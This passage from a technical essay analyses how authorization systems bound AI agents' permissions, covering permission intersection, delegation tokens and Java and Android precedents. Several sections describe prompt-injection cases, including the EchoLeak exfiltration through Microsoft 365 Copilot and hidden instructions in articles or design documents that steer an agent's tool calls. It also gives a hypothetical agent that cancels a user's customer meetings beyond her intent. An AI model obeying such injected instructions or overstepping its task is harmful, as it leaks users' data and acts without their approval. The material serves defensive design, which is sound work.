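where ∪ combines two sets. P is what the role's own policy allows, R is what resources grant to the role, B is the boundary, S is the session policy, D is what resources grant directly to the session, and X is everything that any policy explicitly denies. If nobody supplied a session policy, S excludes nothing. Permissions in D join after both ceilings have already applied, so neither the boundary nor the session policy can remove them unless it contains an explicit deny.

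To make the boundary hold for an agent, an administrator can name the agent's role in resource policies, rather than a session or a wildcard with a condition. She can also add an explicit deny to the boundary for anything the agent must never touch, such as the company's stored passwords. Leaving those passwords off the boundary's list of allowed services protects them only until someone grants access through a resource policy.

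## Does the intersection rule preserve least privilege?

The intersection rule preserves least privilege only if each permission that the task doesn't need is missing from at least one ceiling. Otherwise, it only sets an upper limit on the agent's permissions, which may be far above what the task requires.

The case for even that bound rests on an argument about a compromised agent, one whose calls an attacker chooses, for example through prompt injection:

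1. The system checks every request the agent makes.
2. Each ceiling states what its owner really allows.
3. The system evaluates all the ceilings at the same moment and at the same level of detail.
4. The agent can bring about only what its permissions allow it to do.

A compromised agent therefore can't bring about anything that even one party's ceiling excludes. None of the premises concerns the language model, so this holds even if the model obeys every hidden instruction it reads. That is the rule's main appeal, since nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore such instructions.

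### The formal part

Two steps of the argument use only set theory. Let E be the intersection of the existing ceilings, and let D be a new ceiling.

**Adding a ceiling never adds a permission.** In symbols, E ∩ D ⊆ E. Any permission in E ∩ D is in both E and D, so it was already in E. An administrator who adds a limit therefore can't give the agent anything new, provided the program really computes an intersection. (Alexandria's published code doesn't, which is how a new ceiling could give an agent four tools instead of none.)

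**The intersection of two sets closed under the same rules is itself closed.** Suppose A and B are closed, p is in A ∩ B, and p implies q. Both sets contain p and are closed, so both contain q, and q is in A ∩ B. A server can therefore save the result in a new token and expand it later by the same rules without adding permissions. This can fail for an Author's token on EmDash because roles and tokens there have different rules.

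The second proof also covers rules that need two permissions at once. In an example from *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2* (Gong and Schemers, 1998), separate permissions to read and to write together imply a combined "read,write" permission. If both separate permissions are in A ∩ B, then both are in A and both are in B, so A and B each contain the combined permission.

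### When every ceiling is too high

Least privilege requires E to equal T, the permissions that the task needs. The intersection rule guarantees only that E lies within each ceiling, so an unneeded permission stays in E if every party allowed it.

AuthZed's *Agent authorization* describes a chief executive who asks an agent to draft a competitive analysis. She can also dismiss employees, cancel customer contracts and approve wire transfers. Suppose the company's software offers only read, write and admin permissions, which AuthZed says is typical. The company gives the agent an `admin` ceiling because it does many kinds of tasks, and the agent's token carries `admin` too. The executive's permissions, the agent's ceiling and the token's scope all include wire transfers, so their intersection does too. The agent could therefore approve a fraudulent transfer without exceeding any of the three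 limits.

Better ceilings would fix that case, but they can't always separate the wanted action from the unwanted one. In another of AuthZed's examples, a user asks an agent to clear her schedule so that she can focus, and it cancels all her customer meetings. If she had wanted to cancel only internal meetings, the agent would still have needed permission to cancel meetings. Finer permissions, which AuthZed sells software for, could protect the customer meetings, but only if somebody had thought beforehand to distinguish them from internal ones.

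### Requests that bypass the check

The rule has no effect on a request that never reaches the check. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (2012) describes this problem on phones. Android's middleware, the layer between apps and the operating system's kernel, checked communication between apps. But apps could bypass this check by communicating through files or a local network connection, which the kernel controlled. The paper concludes that both layers need protection.

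An agent with a shell has the same kind of alternative route. Its application may check every call to the article tools, but the agent could use the shell to send a request directly to the site's web API with a key stored on the machine. The best reply is to put the check where the data is, so every route passes through it, and to keep broad keys away from the agent. This defends the premise, but the rule still restricts the agent only as much as the least protected route does.

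Complete checking also takes a lot of work to maintain. Oracle (2024) counted more than 1,000 methods that needed permission checks in Java, a programming language whose libraries once enforced permissions on code. Abadi and Fournet's *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003) reports that programmers on Microsoft's similar platform often replaced the full check with a riskier one to save time.

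### Agents with no user

An autonomous agent runs without a signed-in user, so the formula includes no user permissions. The bound still holds for the remaining ceilings, but if one developer wrote both the agent's ceiling and its token's scopes, any mistake in that developer's judgment will probably be in both.

Least privilege then depends mostly on the agent's ceiling. WorkOS advises developers to list the tools the agent can call, find the permission each one requires, and put only those permissions in the ceiling. It warns against copying a person's role, which would be too broad. This method removes permissions that the agent could never use, but it leaves those that the agent uses on some runs and doesn't need on the current one.

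Many agents without a signed-in user still act on somebody's request. The GitHub workflow that Noma tested started when a stranger posted an issue. If the workflow had treated that stranger as its user, the intersection would have excluded the private repositories. WorkOS considers credentials that aren't tied to a user right for a background service but wrong for anything a person triggers. An agent that starts on a timer has no such person, so its developer has to set the ceiling correctly.

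### Agents that outlive their owner's job

A user's permissions can also be the wrong limit for an agent. AuthZed describes an agent that handles customer service with an employee's permissions. When the employee changes jobs or leaves the company, the agent loses access to its tools, although customers still need answers. WorkOS's delegated agents are cut off even earlier. They can't renew their tokens once the user's session ends, so they stop when their current tokens expire.

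The rule works as designed in both cases. The company's mistake was to treat one employee's permissions as what the company allows. AuthZed's alternative is to give the agent its own identity and make a team or manager accountable for it. That keeps the service running, but it makes the agent autonomous and removes the limit that the employee's permissions provided. For a team's work, the company could base the ceiling on the team's function instead of the employee's permissions, and still apply the permissions of each customer or colleague the agent serves.

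### Ceilings from different moments

A cached token can contain permissions that the user has since lost. The usual remedy is a shorter token lifetime or a fresh check on every call, but even recent readings of the ceilings are not enough if the system takes them at different times.

Suppose a server stores a user's permissions for five minutes but looks up the agent's ceiling on every call. The server stores her permissions at 10:00, and at 10:01 an administrator removes her right to issue refunds. At 10:02, a colleague adds refunds to the agent's ceiling, expecting that only the finance team will be able to use them. At 10:03, the agent issues a refund on her behalf. Both lists contained the permission when the server read them, but the user and the agent never held it at the same time. WorkOS avoids this error by calculating the whole intersection when it issues or renews a token, so the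 result may be a few minutes old but was correct when calculated.

The ceilings must also be equally detailed. If a user may refund up to $50 and the agent's ceiling says only "refunds", a program that compares names will find a match and may lose the $50 limit. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011), a study of phone apps and websites, notes that permissions can be hierarchical, temporary or monetary. The intersection must take the lower level, the shorter period or the smaller amount, so each kind of limit needs its own method of comparison.

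### Permission and authority

The hardest premise to defend is that an agent can bring about only what its permissions allow. Felt and colleagues found that the Settings app on Android 2.2 accepted messages from any other app. An app with no permission to control Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking could send Settings a message to turn them on or off, and Settings would do it with its own permissions.

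The computer scientist Mark S. Miller distinguishes a program's permissions, which are the operations it may perform directly, from its authority, which is everything it can cause to happen, including through other programs that respond to what it does. (Hardy used "authority" more narrowly, for the rights a program holds.) In Miller's terms, the app had the authority to turn on location tracking even though it had no permission to do so.

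The intersection rule calculates permissions, so it doesn't account for what other programs do in response to a permitted action. Suppose the editor's assistant may edit drafts but not publish them, and a script on the site publishes every finished draft at midnight. The assistant can get a draft published by marking it as finished. Every check works correctly, but the text still reaches the public page without approval from anyone who has the right to publish.

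A system could respond by limiting the script to the assistant's own permissions when the script publishes the assistant's drafts. But the site's owner may have installed the script so that people without permission to publish could get their work online. The permissions alone don't show whether the extra authority is a flaw or the script's purpose.

### A channel with many readers

People can also gain authority through an agent. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a hypothetical case from the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel, where it uses the officer's credentials. A junior analyst asks it about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent retrieves files that include executive salaries and posts its answer in the channel. The system checked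 whether the officer could open the files, but the answer reveals the chief executive's salary to everyone in the channel, including the analyst.

The simplest correction is to count the analyst as the user, because the analyst asked the question. But that fails if the officer asks the next question in the same channel. Kolhe's proposal covers both cases. Before retrieving anything, the system would intersect the permissions of everyone who will see the answer:

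effective = cl(agent) ∩ cl(token) ∩ cl(reader 1) ∩ … ∩ cl(reader n)

The agent's credential then couldn't fetch the salaries at all. Kolhe prefers this to filtering the finished answer, which may miss something.

Under the intersection rule, each additional reader can only narrow what the agent may retrieve. In a channel of 200 people that includes one outside contractor, the agent may be unable to read anything the contractor can't, which could make it useless for most of the channel's work. A private reply to the person who asked would need only that person's permissions. The calculation also covers only the people in the channel when the agent answers, so someone who joins later and scrolls back may read an answer that the rule would have withheld from them.

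Kolhe leads product work on AI agents at Okta, which sells software for this purpose, and cites four security flaws from 2025 as evidence for the proposal. These flaws support it only weakly, because intersecting the permissions of the people in the channel would not have stopped any of the attacks unless the system had also controlled where the agent could send data and who could sign in. In three of the attacks, data went to an attacker's server, which would not have been on any list of channel members. In the fourth, an attacker needed only a user's email address and a secret that was the same everywhere to impersonate that user in ServiceNow's software.

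### Java intersects everyone on the call stack

Java's designers extended the intersection to other programs in the late 1990s, when browsers ran small Java programs from websites. Such a program could call one of Java's own libraries, which had full access to the machine, and might cause it to delete a file. Java 1.2 therefore gave each piece of code permissions based on where it came from and who had signed it. Before a sensitive operation, Java checked that every piece of code on the call stack, the list of unfinished calls, had the required permission. Gong and Schemers described the running program's permissions as the intersection of the permissions of all the code involved.

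There was one exception. Java's time library has to read a file of time zones even when the program that asks for the time may not read files. The library could declare that it took responsibility for an operation, and Java then ignored the permissions of its callers. The check worked backward from the most recent call:

```
For each piece of code on the stack, newest first
  if it lacks the permission, refuse
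  if it has taken responsibility, allow
If the stack runs out, allow
```

*Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) translates this procedure into a formal logic and proves that it never allows access that the logic can't justify. It also reports that vendors differed on the last line, with Sun and Microsoft allowing the operation when the stack ran out and Netscape refusing it.

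Gong and Schemers claimed that intersecting permissions automatically implemented least privilege. This was too strong, because Java's system code had every permission by default in their own design. To come closer to least privilege, they suggested dividing the system code into parts with separate permissions, which would change the maximum permissions of each part but leave the intersection rule the same. They tested the speed of permission checks but not their resistance to attack. With 22 entries on the stack, a check took about 0.33 milliseconds when Java skipped repeated and fully trusted code, and 1.4 milliseconds when it didn't.

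During development, features unrelated to security stopped working because some caller lacked a permission. Gong and Schemers considered this useful because it made developers examine their code. But the burden continued after development. In 2024, Oracle counted 1,200 methods that had to take responsibility as the time library did, and a mistake in any of them could create a security hole. OpenJDK's *JEP 486*, a proposal from the project that develops Java, reports that very few applications turned the system on. Most of those granted their code every permission, so the intersection excluded nothing. The project marked the system for removal in 2021, and Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* confirms that current Java no longer supports it.

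### Code that has already returned

Stack inspection also ignored code that had already returned. Abadi and Fournet describe a trusted program that asks an untrusted plugin for the name of a temporary file and then deletes that file. The plugin returns the name of the password file instead. By the time the program deletes the file, the plugin is no longer on the stack, so Java checks only the trusted code's permissions and allows the deletion, even though the plugin chose the file.

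Abadi and Fournet's solution was to intersect the permissions of all the code that has run, including code that has finished. The system stores a set of current permissions. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system removes any permissions that code lacks from the set, and doesn't restore them when the code returns.

| Step | Stack inspection | History-based control |
|---|---|---|
| The program starts | May delete files | May delete files |
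| The plugin runs | May not | May not |
| The plugin returns a file name | May delete files | May not |
| The program tries to delete the file | Succeeds | Fails |

History-based control never allows more than stack inspection if both start with the same permissions and follow the calling convention that Abadi and Fournet adopt. It can allow much less, because one call to an untrusted plugin reduces the permissions of all the code that runs afterwards. A program can therefore regain permissions, up to its original ones, but it should first check what the plugin returned, for example that the file is in the folder for temporary files.

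Abadi and Fournet tested the idea on short examples and partly implemented it, but did not build it into a full platform or measure its speed. They expected few existing libraries to need to restore permissions, but did not count how many would. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann agree that code that has finished running can influence a sensitive operation under stack inspection, and that the history-based method is safe. They object that the method may stop code that has permission.

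### IPC Inspection intersects permissions between apps

Felt and colleagues applied a similar rule to messages between separate Android apps. Their system, IPC Inspection, is named after interprocess communication, the exchange of messages between running programs. When a requester R sends a message to another app D, the system reduces D's permissions:

new permissions of D = old permissions of D ∩ permissions of R

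R's own permissions stay the same. If D then sends a message to a third app, both R's and D's permissions limit that app, so R can't avoid the rule by passing a request through a chain of apps. To keep one request from disabling an app that the user also needs, the system normally starts a separate copy of the app for each request that would reduce its permissions.

Of the 872 apps the researchers examined, 320 had permissions and accepted messages from other apps. They then looked for usable attacks in the 16 apps that came with Android and found 15 vulnerabilities in five of them, including the one in Settings. IPC Inspection blocked every attack they had built. Of the three precedents, this one provides the best evidence that the rule can stop real attacks, although the researchers chose the attacks themselves and their search tool probably missed some.

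But the rule made some apps need more permissions. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, used a separate app to scan barcodes. Under IPC Inspection, the scanner could use the camera only if Beer Cloud also had camera permission, though Beer Cloud never used the camera itself. ScrobbleDroid, which recorded the songs a user played, would have needed four more permissions to communicate with the music player. The player ran continuously and couldn't start separate copies, so one request from an app with fewer permissions could have reduced the player's permissions until it closed. Felt and colleagues suggested asking the user for temporary permission in such cases, but did not test whether people would understand the question.

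They also chose not to reduce an app's permissions when it received a reply. If they had, because the scanner had no location permission, Beer Cloud would have lost access to the user's location after scanning a bottle and could not have looked for nearby bars. The researchers accepted that a malicious reply could mislead an app, but considered this uncommon.

### A document the agent has already read

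Malicious tool replies are a main route of attack on AI agents. When the editor's assistant calls `content_get`, the tool returns an article and finishes, much like the plugin that returned a file name. The article's text stays in the context that the model uses to choose its next action. A rule that counts only the programs currently running leaves out the article's author, even if a line in the article determines the next call.

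The problem occurred in a product in EchoLeak, one of Kolhe's four cases. An attacker sent an email with hidden instructions to someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The recipient didn't have to open it. Copilot retrieved the email along with the recipient's files and put sensitive data from them into a web address that led to the attacker's server. The recipient had permission to open all of those files. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

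A history-based rule would treat the sender of the email as another party. After reading the email, Copilot would have only the permissions that the recipient and the sender share, so it couldn't open the recipient's files. But if Copilot had already opened the files, the rule would come too late to keep their contents from the model. It might not stop the leak either, because an outsider is normally allowed to send requests to their own server. Felt and colleagues explicitly exclude this problem. Their rule controls access to data but doesn't stop a program from passing on data it obtained legitimately.

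The rule would also block ordinary work. Suppose someone with only the Contributor role drafted the article that the editor wants to correct. Contributors on EmDash can't edit or publish articles, so the intersection would exclude both operations once the assistant had read the draft. This would prevent the contributor's hidden line from getting a rival's piece unpublished, but it would also prevent the assistant from correcting the date for the editor.

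Abadi and Fournet proposed restoring permissions after a check, which is easy for a file name but unreliable for a page of prose. This could work if a model extracted only a simple value from the untrusted text. For example, a model with no tools could read the article and return only the old date. An ordinary program would confirm that it was a date, restore the editor's permissions and replace it with the date she supplied. The contributor might still cause the wrong date to be changed, but could not make the assistant unpublish anything.

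## Passing permissions from one agent to another

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, which then needs permissions too. Attenuation means that the permissions an agent passes on can be narrower than its own but never wider. An assistant that may read and update an article could let a fact-checking agent read it, but could not let that agent publish it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) treats keeping such limits intact as a separate problem from prompt injection. The limits can fail without an attack, because a well-behaved agent can hand over its whole token.

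### Acting for a user or as the user

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones et al., 2020) distinguishes delegation from impersonation. When an agent impersonates a user, the service that receives its request can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, so the service can see who is acting and for whom. Delegation also lets an administrator revoke the agent's access without affecting the user's account, an advantage that OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* emphasizes.

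Red Hat, which sells open-source business software, makes two complaints about impersonation. An attacker who takes over the agent gets everything the user's token allows, and a chain of agents appears in the logs as one person. The complaint about logs is sound, but the first doesn't always apply, because Jones et al. allow impersonation to be limited in scope, time or number of uses. Even a limited impersonation token doesn't name the agent, though, so the service can't look up the agent's own ceiling and has to trust that whoever issued the token applied it.

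### Two users and two agents

In May 2026, Red Hat described a demonstration of delegation that it had built. The demonstration uses five documents from an imaginary company, four of which require membership of a department. Each user and agent has a list of departments. A policy engine, a separate program that decides on access, keeps only the departments that appear on the list of every user and agent in the chain. The agents take no part in this decision and carry no tokens. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) explains that an agent's name also grants no access, so an agent deployed as `summarizer-everything` would have none until someone wrote a policy for it.

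Alice belongs to Engineering and Finance. She asks `summarizer-tech`, which covers the same two departments, to summarize a document, and it asks `reviewer-ops`, which covers Engineering and Admin, for a second opinion. Bob belongs to Finance and Admin. Red Hat follows his request only as far as the first agent, but its lists determine the rest:

| Whose limits apply | Alice's request | Bob's request |
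|---|---|---|
| The user's alone | Engineering, Finance | Finance, Admin |
| The user's and `summarizer-tech`'s | Engineering, Finance | Finance |
| All three | Engineering | None |
| The user's and `reviewer-ops`'s, skipping the middle agent | Engineering | Admin |

By the end of the chain, `reviewer-ops` can open the engineering roadmap for Alice but only the public document for Bob. Leaving out the permissions of the middle agent, `summarizer-tech`, would change the result for Bob but not for Alice. `summarizer-tech` could then ask `reviewer-ops` about the Admin policies, which it isn't allowed to open itself, and learn their contents from the reply. A hidden instruction in a finance report could be enough to make it ask.

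### A new token at every step

A central server can enforce the narrowing by issuing a new token for each step. In Red Hat's demonstration, a proxy in front of the agents intercepts Alice's request and exchanges her login token for one that names both her and the agent. The document service checks the new token's signature and queries the policy engine.

In the token exchange that Jones et al. define, the client sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the user it wants to act for. It can add an actor token, which identifies the party that will use the new token the server issues. Without an actor token, the result can only be impersonation. The subject token may also contain a `may_act` entry, which names a party allowed to act for the user. The server can compare that party with the agent making the request.

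The standard allows the new token to be narrower but lets each deployment decide what it contains. A careless exchange can even spread permissions. If the server doesn't make clients authenticate, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others. A client that lists several scopes and several services is requesting every scope at every service, so a request to read at one service and write at another also covers writing at the first.

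A token can record a chain by nesting one `act` entry inside another, with the current actor outermost and earlier actors inside. Jones et al. specify that the earlier entries are "informational only", so a service deciding on access may consider only the current actor and the token's top-level contents, such as its subject and scopes. For Bob's chain, a service that compared department lists under this rule would check only the lists for Bob and `reviewer-ops`, and would open the Admin policies.

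The rule is safe if the authorization server narrows the scopes at each exchange. Bob's first exchange would leave only Finance, and the second could not restore Admin, so the service would not need to check the middle agent. Red Hat's method instead recalculates permissions from the whole chain. Its advantage is that when an administrator narrows an agent's list, the change affects requests already under way, while scopes written into a token stay there until it expires.

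Red Hat says that its tokens follow the standard's pattern, but it nests the names in the opposite order:

```
Order in RFC 8693              Order in Red Hat's demonstration
sub: alice                     sub: reviewer-ops
  act: reviewer-ops              act: summarizer-tech
    act: summarizer-tech           act: alice
```

Red Hat's document service reads every name, so the order does no harm there. A service that followed the standard would treat `reviewer-ops` as the user and `summarizer-tech` as the current actor. It would ignore Alice, the only human in the chain, and make its decision without applying her limits. Red Hat's earlier post, *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), uses the standard order.

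Services outside the company don't consult its policy engine. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes a gateway that computes the intersection and turns it into a credential that the outside service accepts. For Amazon's file storage, this is a temporary credential with a session policy, valid for 15 minutes in the demonstration. When Carol, who belongs to HR, delegates to `summarizer-tech`, her permissions and the agent's don't overlap, so the gateway issues no credential. Red Hat describes Amazon as a backstop against bugs in the gateway, but the protection is only partial because the gateway writes the session policy. If the gateway wrote a policy that was too broad, Amazon would enforce it as written, and only the role's own permissions would still limit the agent.

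### Tokens that their holders can narrow

With the other method, an agent narrows its own token and passes it on without contacting the server that issued it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token of this kind for cloud services. A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and every request has to satisfy all of them. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a caveat.

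The protection comes from HMAC, a function that combines a message with a secret key to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a storage service issues a macaroon for all its chunks of data, and two successive holders narrow it:

```
signature 0 = HMAC(service's secret key, random identifier)
signature 1 = HMAC(signature 0, "chunk ∈ {100..500}")
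signature 2 = HMAC(signature 1, "operation == read")
```

Each signature is the key for the next one, and a macaroon contains only the latest. An agent that receives the last macaroon sees both caveats and signature 2. To remove the restriction to reading, it would need signature 1, which it can't work out from signature 2. It can add a third caveat, because signature 2 is the key for signature 3. To verify a request, the service starts from its secret key, recomputes the signatures in order and compares the last one with the macaroon's. It then tests each caveat, so it would refuse a request to write to chunk 200 or to read chunk 600.

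A caveat can also require proof from a third party, for example that the user is logged in to another service and belongs to a certain group there. But only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the secret key.

Biscuit, a newer token format, removes that limit by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs a first block that contains the holder's rights, and anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the token. A holder can narrow the token by adding a block of checks, but can't remove an existing block without invalidating the signature. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that a macaroon's caveat is a string of bytes, so every developer must invent a way to write and test conditions. Biscuit supplies a logic language for this. In an example from *Auth Biscuit*, the documentation of a software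 library, the first block gives a user access to `file1` until a set date. The holder then adds a check that requests must come from the local machine. The server provides the current time and the sender's address, and both checks must succeed.

UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Network) uses a chain of signed statements instead of a single token that each holder adds to. In each statement, the current holder identifies the next holder by public key and states what that holder may do. The verifier follows the chain back to the owner of the resource and rejects the chain if any statement grants more than the one before it.

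All three formats prevent an agent from widening a permission when passing it on, but none requires the agent to narrow it. If `summarizer-tech` passes on its macaroon unchanged, `reviewer-ops` gets every permission the macaroon gave `summarizer-tech`. The second agent's own ceiling also doesn't apply unless someone adds it to the token as a caveat or the service checks it separately. A central server can apply both limits even when the agents don't.

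Few systems use these formats so far. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, from the hosting company Fly.io, says that people talk about macaroons more than they implement them. *Macaroons* (Madden, 2024), a presentation on combining macaroons with OAuth, gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them. Red Hat is considering Biscuit for its agents in the longer term.

### Prefixes, ranges and sets

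When each step of a chain states its own permissions, the verifier has to compute what they have in common. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999), an experimental specification (RFC 2693), gives a general procedure for this. An SPKI certificate states who grants a permission, who receives it, whether the recipient may pass it on, what it covers and when it is valid. Two certificates combine only if the recipient of the first issued the second and was allowed to delegate. The result is a grant from the first issuer to the last recipient, covering the intersection of the two permissions and valid for the intersection of the two periods.

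SPKI writes a permission as a list and compares two lists position by position. Suppose the editor gives her assistant some rights over news articles, and the assistant passes rights on to a fact-checking agent. In slightly simplified notation:

```
Editor to assistant
  (article (* prefix news/) (* range 200 to 299) (* set read update publish))
Assistant to fact-checker
  (article (* prefix news/2026/) (* range 250 to 400) (* set read delete))
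Intersection
  (article (* prefix news/2026/) (* range 250 to 299) (* set read))
```

The longer prefix remains because it begins with the shorter one. Two prefixes that diverge, such as `news/` and `sport/`, have no strings in common. For ranges, the result takes the higher of the lower limits and the lower of the upper limits, and for sets it takes the members on both lists. If any position has nothing in common, the whole intersection fails and the fact-checker gets nothing. The assistant tried to grant deletion and articles up to 400, which it didn't have, but the calculation removed both. (As with folder paths, the final slash in a prefix matters.)

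If one list is shorter, SPKI treats the missing positions as unrestricted, so an extra element can only narrow a permission. An assistant that left off the set of operations would therefore pass on all the operations it had.

### One scope name with two meanings

SPKI compares words literally, so the intersection of `write` and `read` is empty even at a service where one implies the other. Ellison et al. note that a system with special meanings for its permissions needs special software to combine them. That software could first add the implied permissions to both lists, as in the single-step calculation.

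This repair works only if everyone uses the same implication rules. Under shared rules, if every scope in a new list S₂ is in cl(S₁), then everything S₂ implies is too, so cl(S₂) ⊆ cl(S₁). An agent can therefore check that it is passing on no more than it has. This is no longer guaranteed when a token is sent to a service with different rules.

Suppose the first agent's service treats `write` as including reading but not deleting, as GitHub does for packages. The agent passes `write` unchanged to a second agent, whose service treats it as including deleting but not reading, as Papermark does for documents. Every signature is valid and the literal intersection is `write`, but the second agent can delete, which the first agent could not, and it cannot read.

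The service that holds the data could expand the permissions at every step of the chain using its own rules. Under those rules, no agent could then have more permissions than an earlier one, but the user might still have granted more than she understood. It is safer for each step to list basic operations that no service expands further, such as read, create and delete. This makes the lists longer and requires the services to agree on what those operations mean.

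### Delegation as a graph of relationships

In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li argue that tokens are poorly suited to storing delegations because their contents can't change after they are issued. Their framework stores each delegation as a relationship in a central database, which the system checks on every request. *Delegation as Data* (2026) demonstrates a similar approach, in which one stable set of policies applies to all grants between an agent and its subagents.

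Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation. Full delegation has no limits and corresponds to impersonation. Scoped delegation covers only some resources or operations. Conditional delegation applies only under certain circumstances, such as within the company's network, and temporal delegation is conditional delegation based on time. Depth-bounded delegation limits how many times agents may pass a permission on, whereas SPKI can only allow or forbid passing it on. Group delegation needs the approval of several people. The core model handles conditions directly, but a depth limit requires an extra relationship for each level. For group delegation, another component has to check the approvals before it records the delegation.

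The framework is an overlay, meaning that it adds agents to a company's existing access rules without changing what people may do. An agent may view a folder if it meets two requirements:

1. A chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person who may view the folder.
2. The agent has an active session in the folder's scope or in a wider one that contains it. (Ibrahim and Li use "scope" for an area such as a project or department.)

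The first requirement is recursive. The system starts from the people who may view the folder, adds the agents they delegated to, then the agents those agents delegated to, and so on. Only agents can receive delegations, so a chain never leads back to a person and picks up that person's permissions. The framework relies on the database engine, OpenFGA, to guarantee that the search ends.

Ibrahim and Li prove that the overlay leaves people's permissions unchanged, and that whenever it allows an agent's request, both requirements hold. The proof doesn't cover everything attenuation should guarantee, because only the last agent needs a session in the folder's scope. If `reviewer-ops` had a session in an Admin scope, it could open the Admin policies for Bob even though `summarizer-tech` had no session there. Strict narrowing requires an ordering of scopes, which the paper leaves to whoever designs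 the policy.

One argument for skipping the middle agent is that, under strict attenuation, an agent that only coordinates others must hold every permission that any of them needs, which makes it the most valuable target. In Ibrahim and Li's model, a coordinator could delegate work on a project without having access to it. But the coordinator could still misuse the other agents' access by giving them harmful tasks.

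The requirements also don't depend on whom the agent is currently working for. The person who may view the folder and whose delegations reach the agent can be someone else. If Alice and Bob both delegate to the same agent, and it has an active session in the right scope, it could open a folder that only Alice may view, even when it is working for Bob. Giving the agent a separate identity for each user would prevent this.

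In the paper's example of a team of coding agents, a design document contains an instruction to push code to production. The agent that reads the document can't push code because only the coding agent has write access to the repository, so the direct attack fails. But the reading agent could include the instruction in its summary, and the coordinator might then use a valid delegation to have the coding agent carry it out.

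The evaluation measures speed. The researchers modeled file sharing similar to Google Drive and a workplace chat similar to Slack in 13 scenarios, the largest with about 786,000 relationships. Each scenario ran 1,000 operations on a laptop-class processor. The median access check took less than 7 milliseconds, at most 1.32 times as long as without the overlay. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long, so a minority of requests slowed down much more. Part of the difference may come from the test design, since one in five operations changed the database in the overlay runs and none did in the runs without it. The evaluation used synthetic data and involved no real agents or attacks. Chains extended at most two steps beyond the first agent, so the results are limited evidence about long chains.

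### Drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the token exchange standard and the experimental SPKI specification, has received several proposals for agent delegation in 2026. They are all still Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after about six months unless renewed.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and validate the actor chain, which RFC 8693 treats as informational. They differ partly in how much of the chain the recipient sees. This draft is dated June 15 and expires on December 17. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for `act` entries across several kinds of token, because existing standards don't describe actors consistently. That draft is dated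 April 30 and expires on November 1.

Miller (2026) proposes in *Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP)* to enforce attenuation with signatures that prevent any step from widening the scopes. *ZTIP* also ties a token to a fingerprint of the user's signed intent, so that an agent can't use the token for anything inconsistent with the original request. Deciding what is inconsistent is the difficult part, and a signature can't do it. The draft is an individual submission that no IETF group has adopted, and it expires on October 29. Under *Rego Policy in OAuth*, a June 2026 draft, the authorization carries a whole policy, and the system checks each of the agent's actions against it.

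### Revocation, offline checking and audit

A service that checks tokens without contacting anyone can't learn that a user has just withdrawn a permission. Each approach therefore has to give up some independence or accept some delay:

| Approach | Withdrawing a permission | Working offline | Record of who delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Tokens already issued may work until they expire | Services can verify signed tokens, but each new step needs the server | Nested `act` entries, if the server adds them |
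| Macaroons | Short lifetimes, a revocation list or a fresh proof | Holders can narrow them, but only the issuing service can verify them | Caveats, without the names of those who added them |
| Biscuit | Short lifetimes or a revocation list | Holders can narrow them, and anyone with the public key can verify them | Blocks, usually without the names of those who added them |
| SPKI certificates | Expiry dates, dated revocation lists or an online check | Possible while the certificates and lists are valid | The key of every issuer and recipient |
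| Relationship database | Takes effect at the next check | Not possible | Current delegations, plus any log of past ones |

With token exchange, revoking Alice's login token doesn't necessarily revoke the tokens that agents obtained with it. Jones et al. leave this choice to each implementation, and the token in their example lasts only one minute. Ellison et al. recommend choosing a validity period by asking how long the issuer can tolerate others acting on a statement it knows to be false. That might be an hour for a draft article. For a wire transfer it might be zero, in which case SPKI offers an online check that is valid for a single decision. Biscuit gives each block its own revocation identifier, so a service can revoke access for one agent and everyone it delegated to without affecting agents earlier in the chain.

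Deleting a delegation from Ibrahim and Li's database ends the agent's access at the next check only if no other chain supports the same access. If Alice withdraws her delegation but Bob's still reaches the agent, the agent keeps its access to any folder that Bob may view. To stop the agent altogether, an administrator has to remove its sessions or every chain that leads to it.

In an audit, an investigator usually needs to know who was allowed to act at an earlier time. The database shows only who may act now, so someone has to keep a log of the changes. A nested token keeps the agents' names with the request, but that record is only as reliable as the server that wrote it, and every service in the chain can see the names of all the agents before it. Prasad and colleagues' draft includes options that disclose only part of the chain, which protects the agents' privacy but makes it harder for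 an individual service to reconstruct what happened.

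## Permissions that accumulate over time and across tools

The intersection rule can only narrow what an agent may do at a given moment. Over a long session, an agent's token usually changes by the opposite operation, a union. An assistant that has read a report and now has to correct it needs permission to write. It will probably have to read again afterwards, so its client asks for a token that covers both. If S₀ is the first token's list of scopes, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the scopes that later calls turn out to need, then after n additions the token carries

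Sₙ = S₀ ∪ R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

The user's and the agent's ceilings still apply to every call, but the token's ceiling only rises. Once it covers everything the other ceilings allow, it no longer restricts the agent.

### A refusal that names the missing scope

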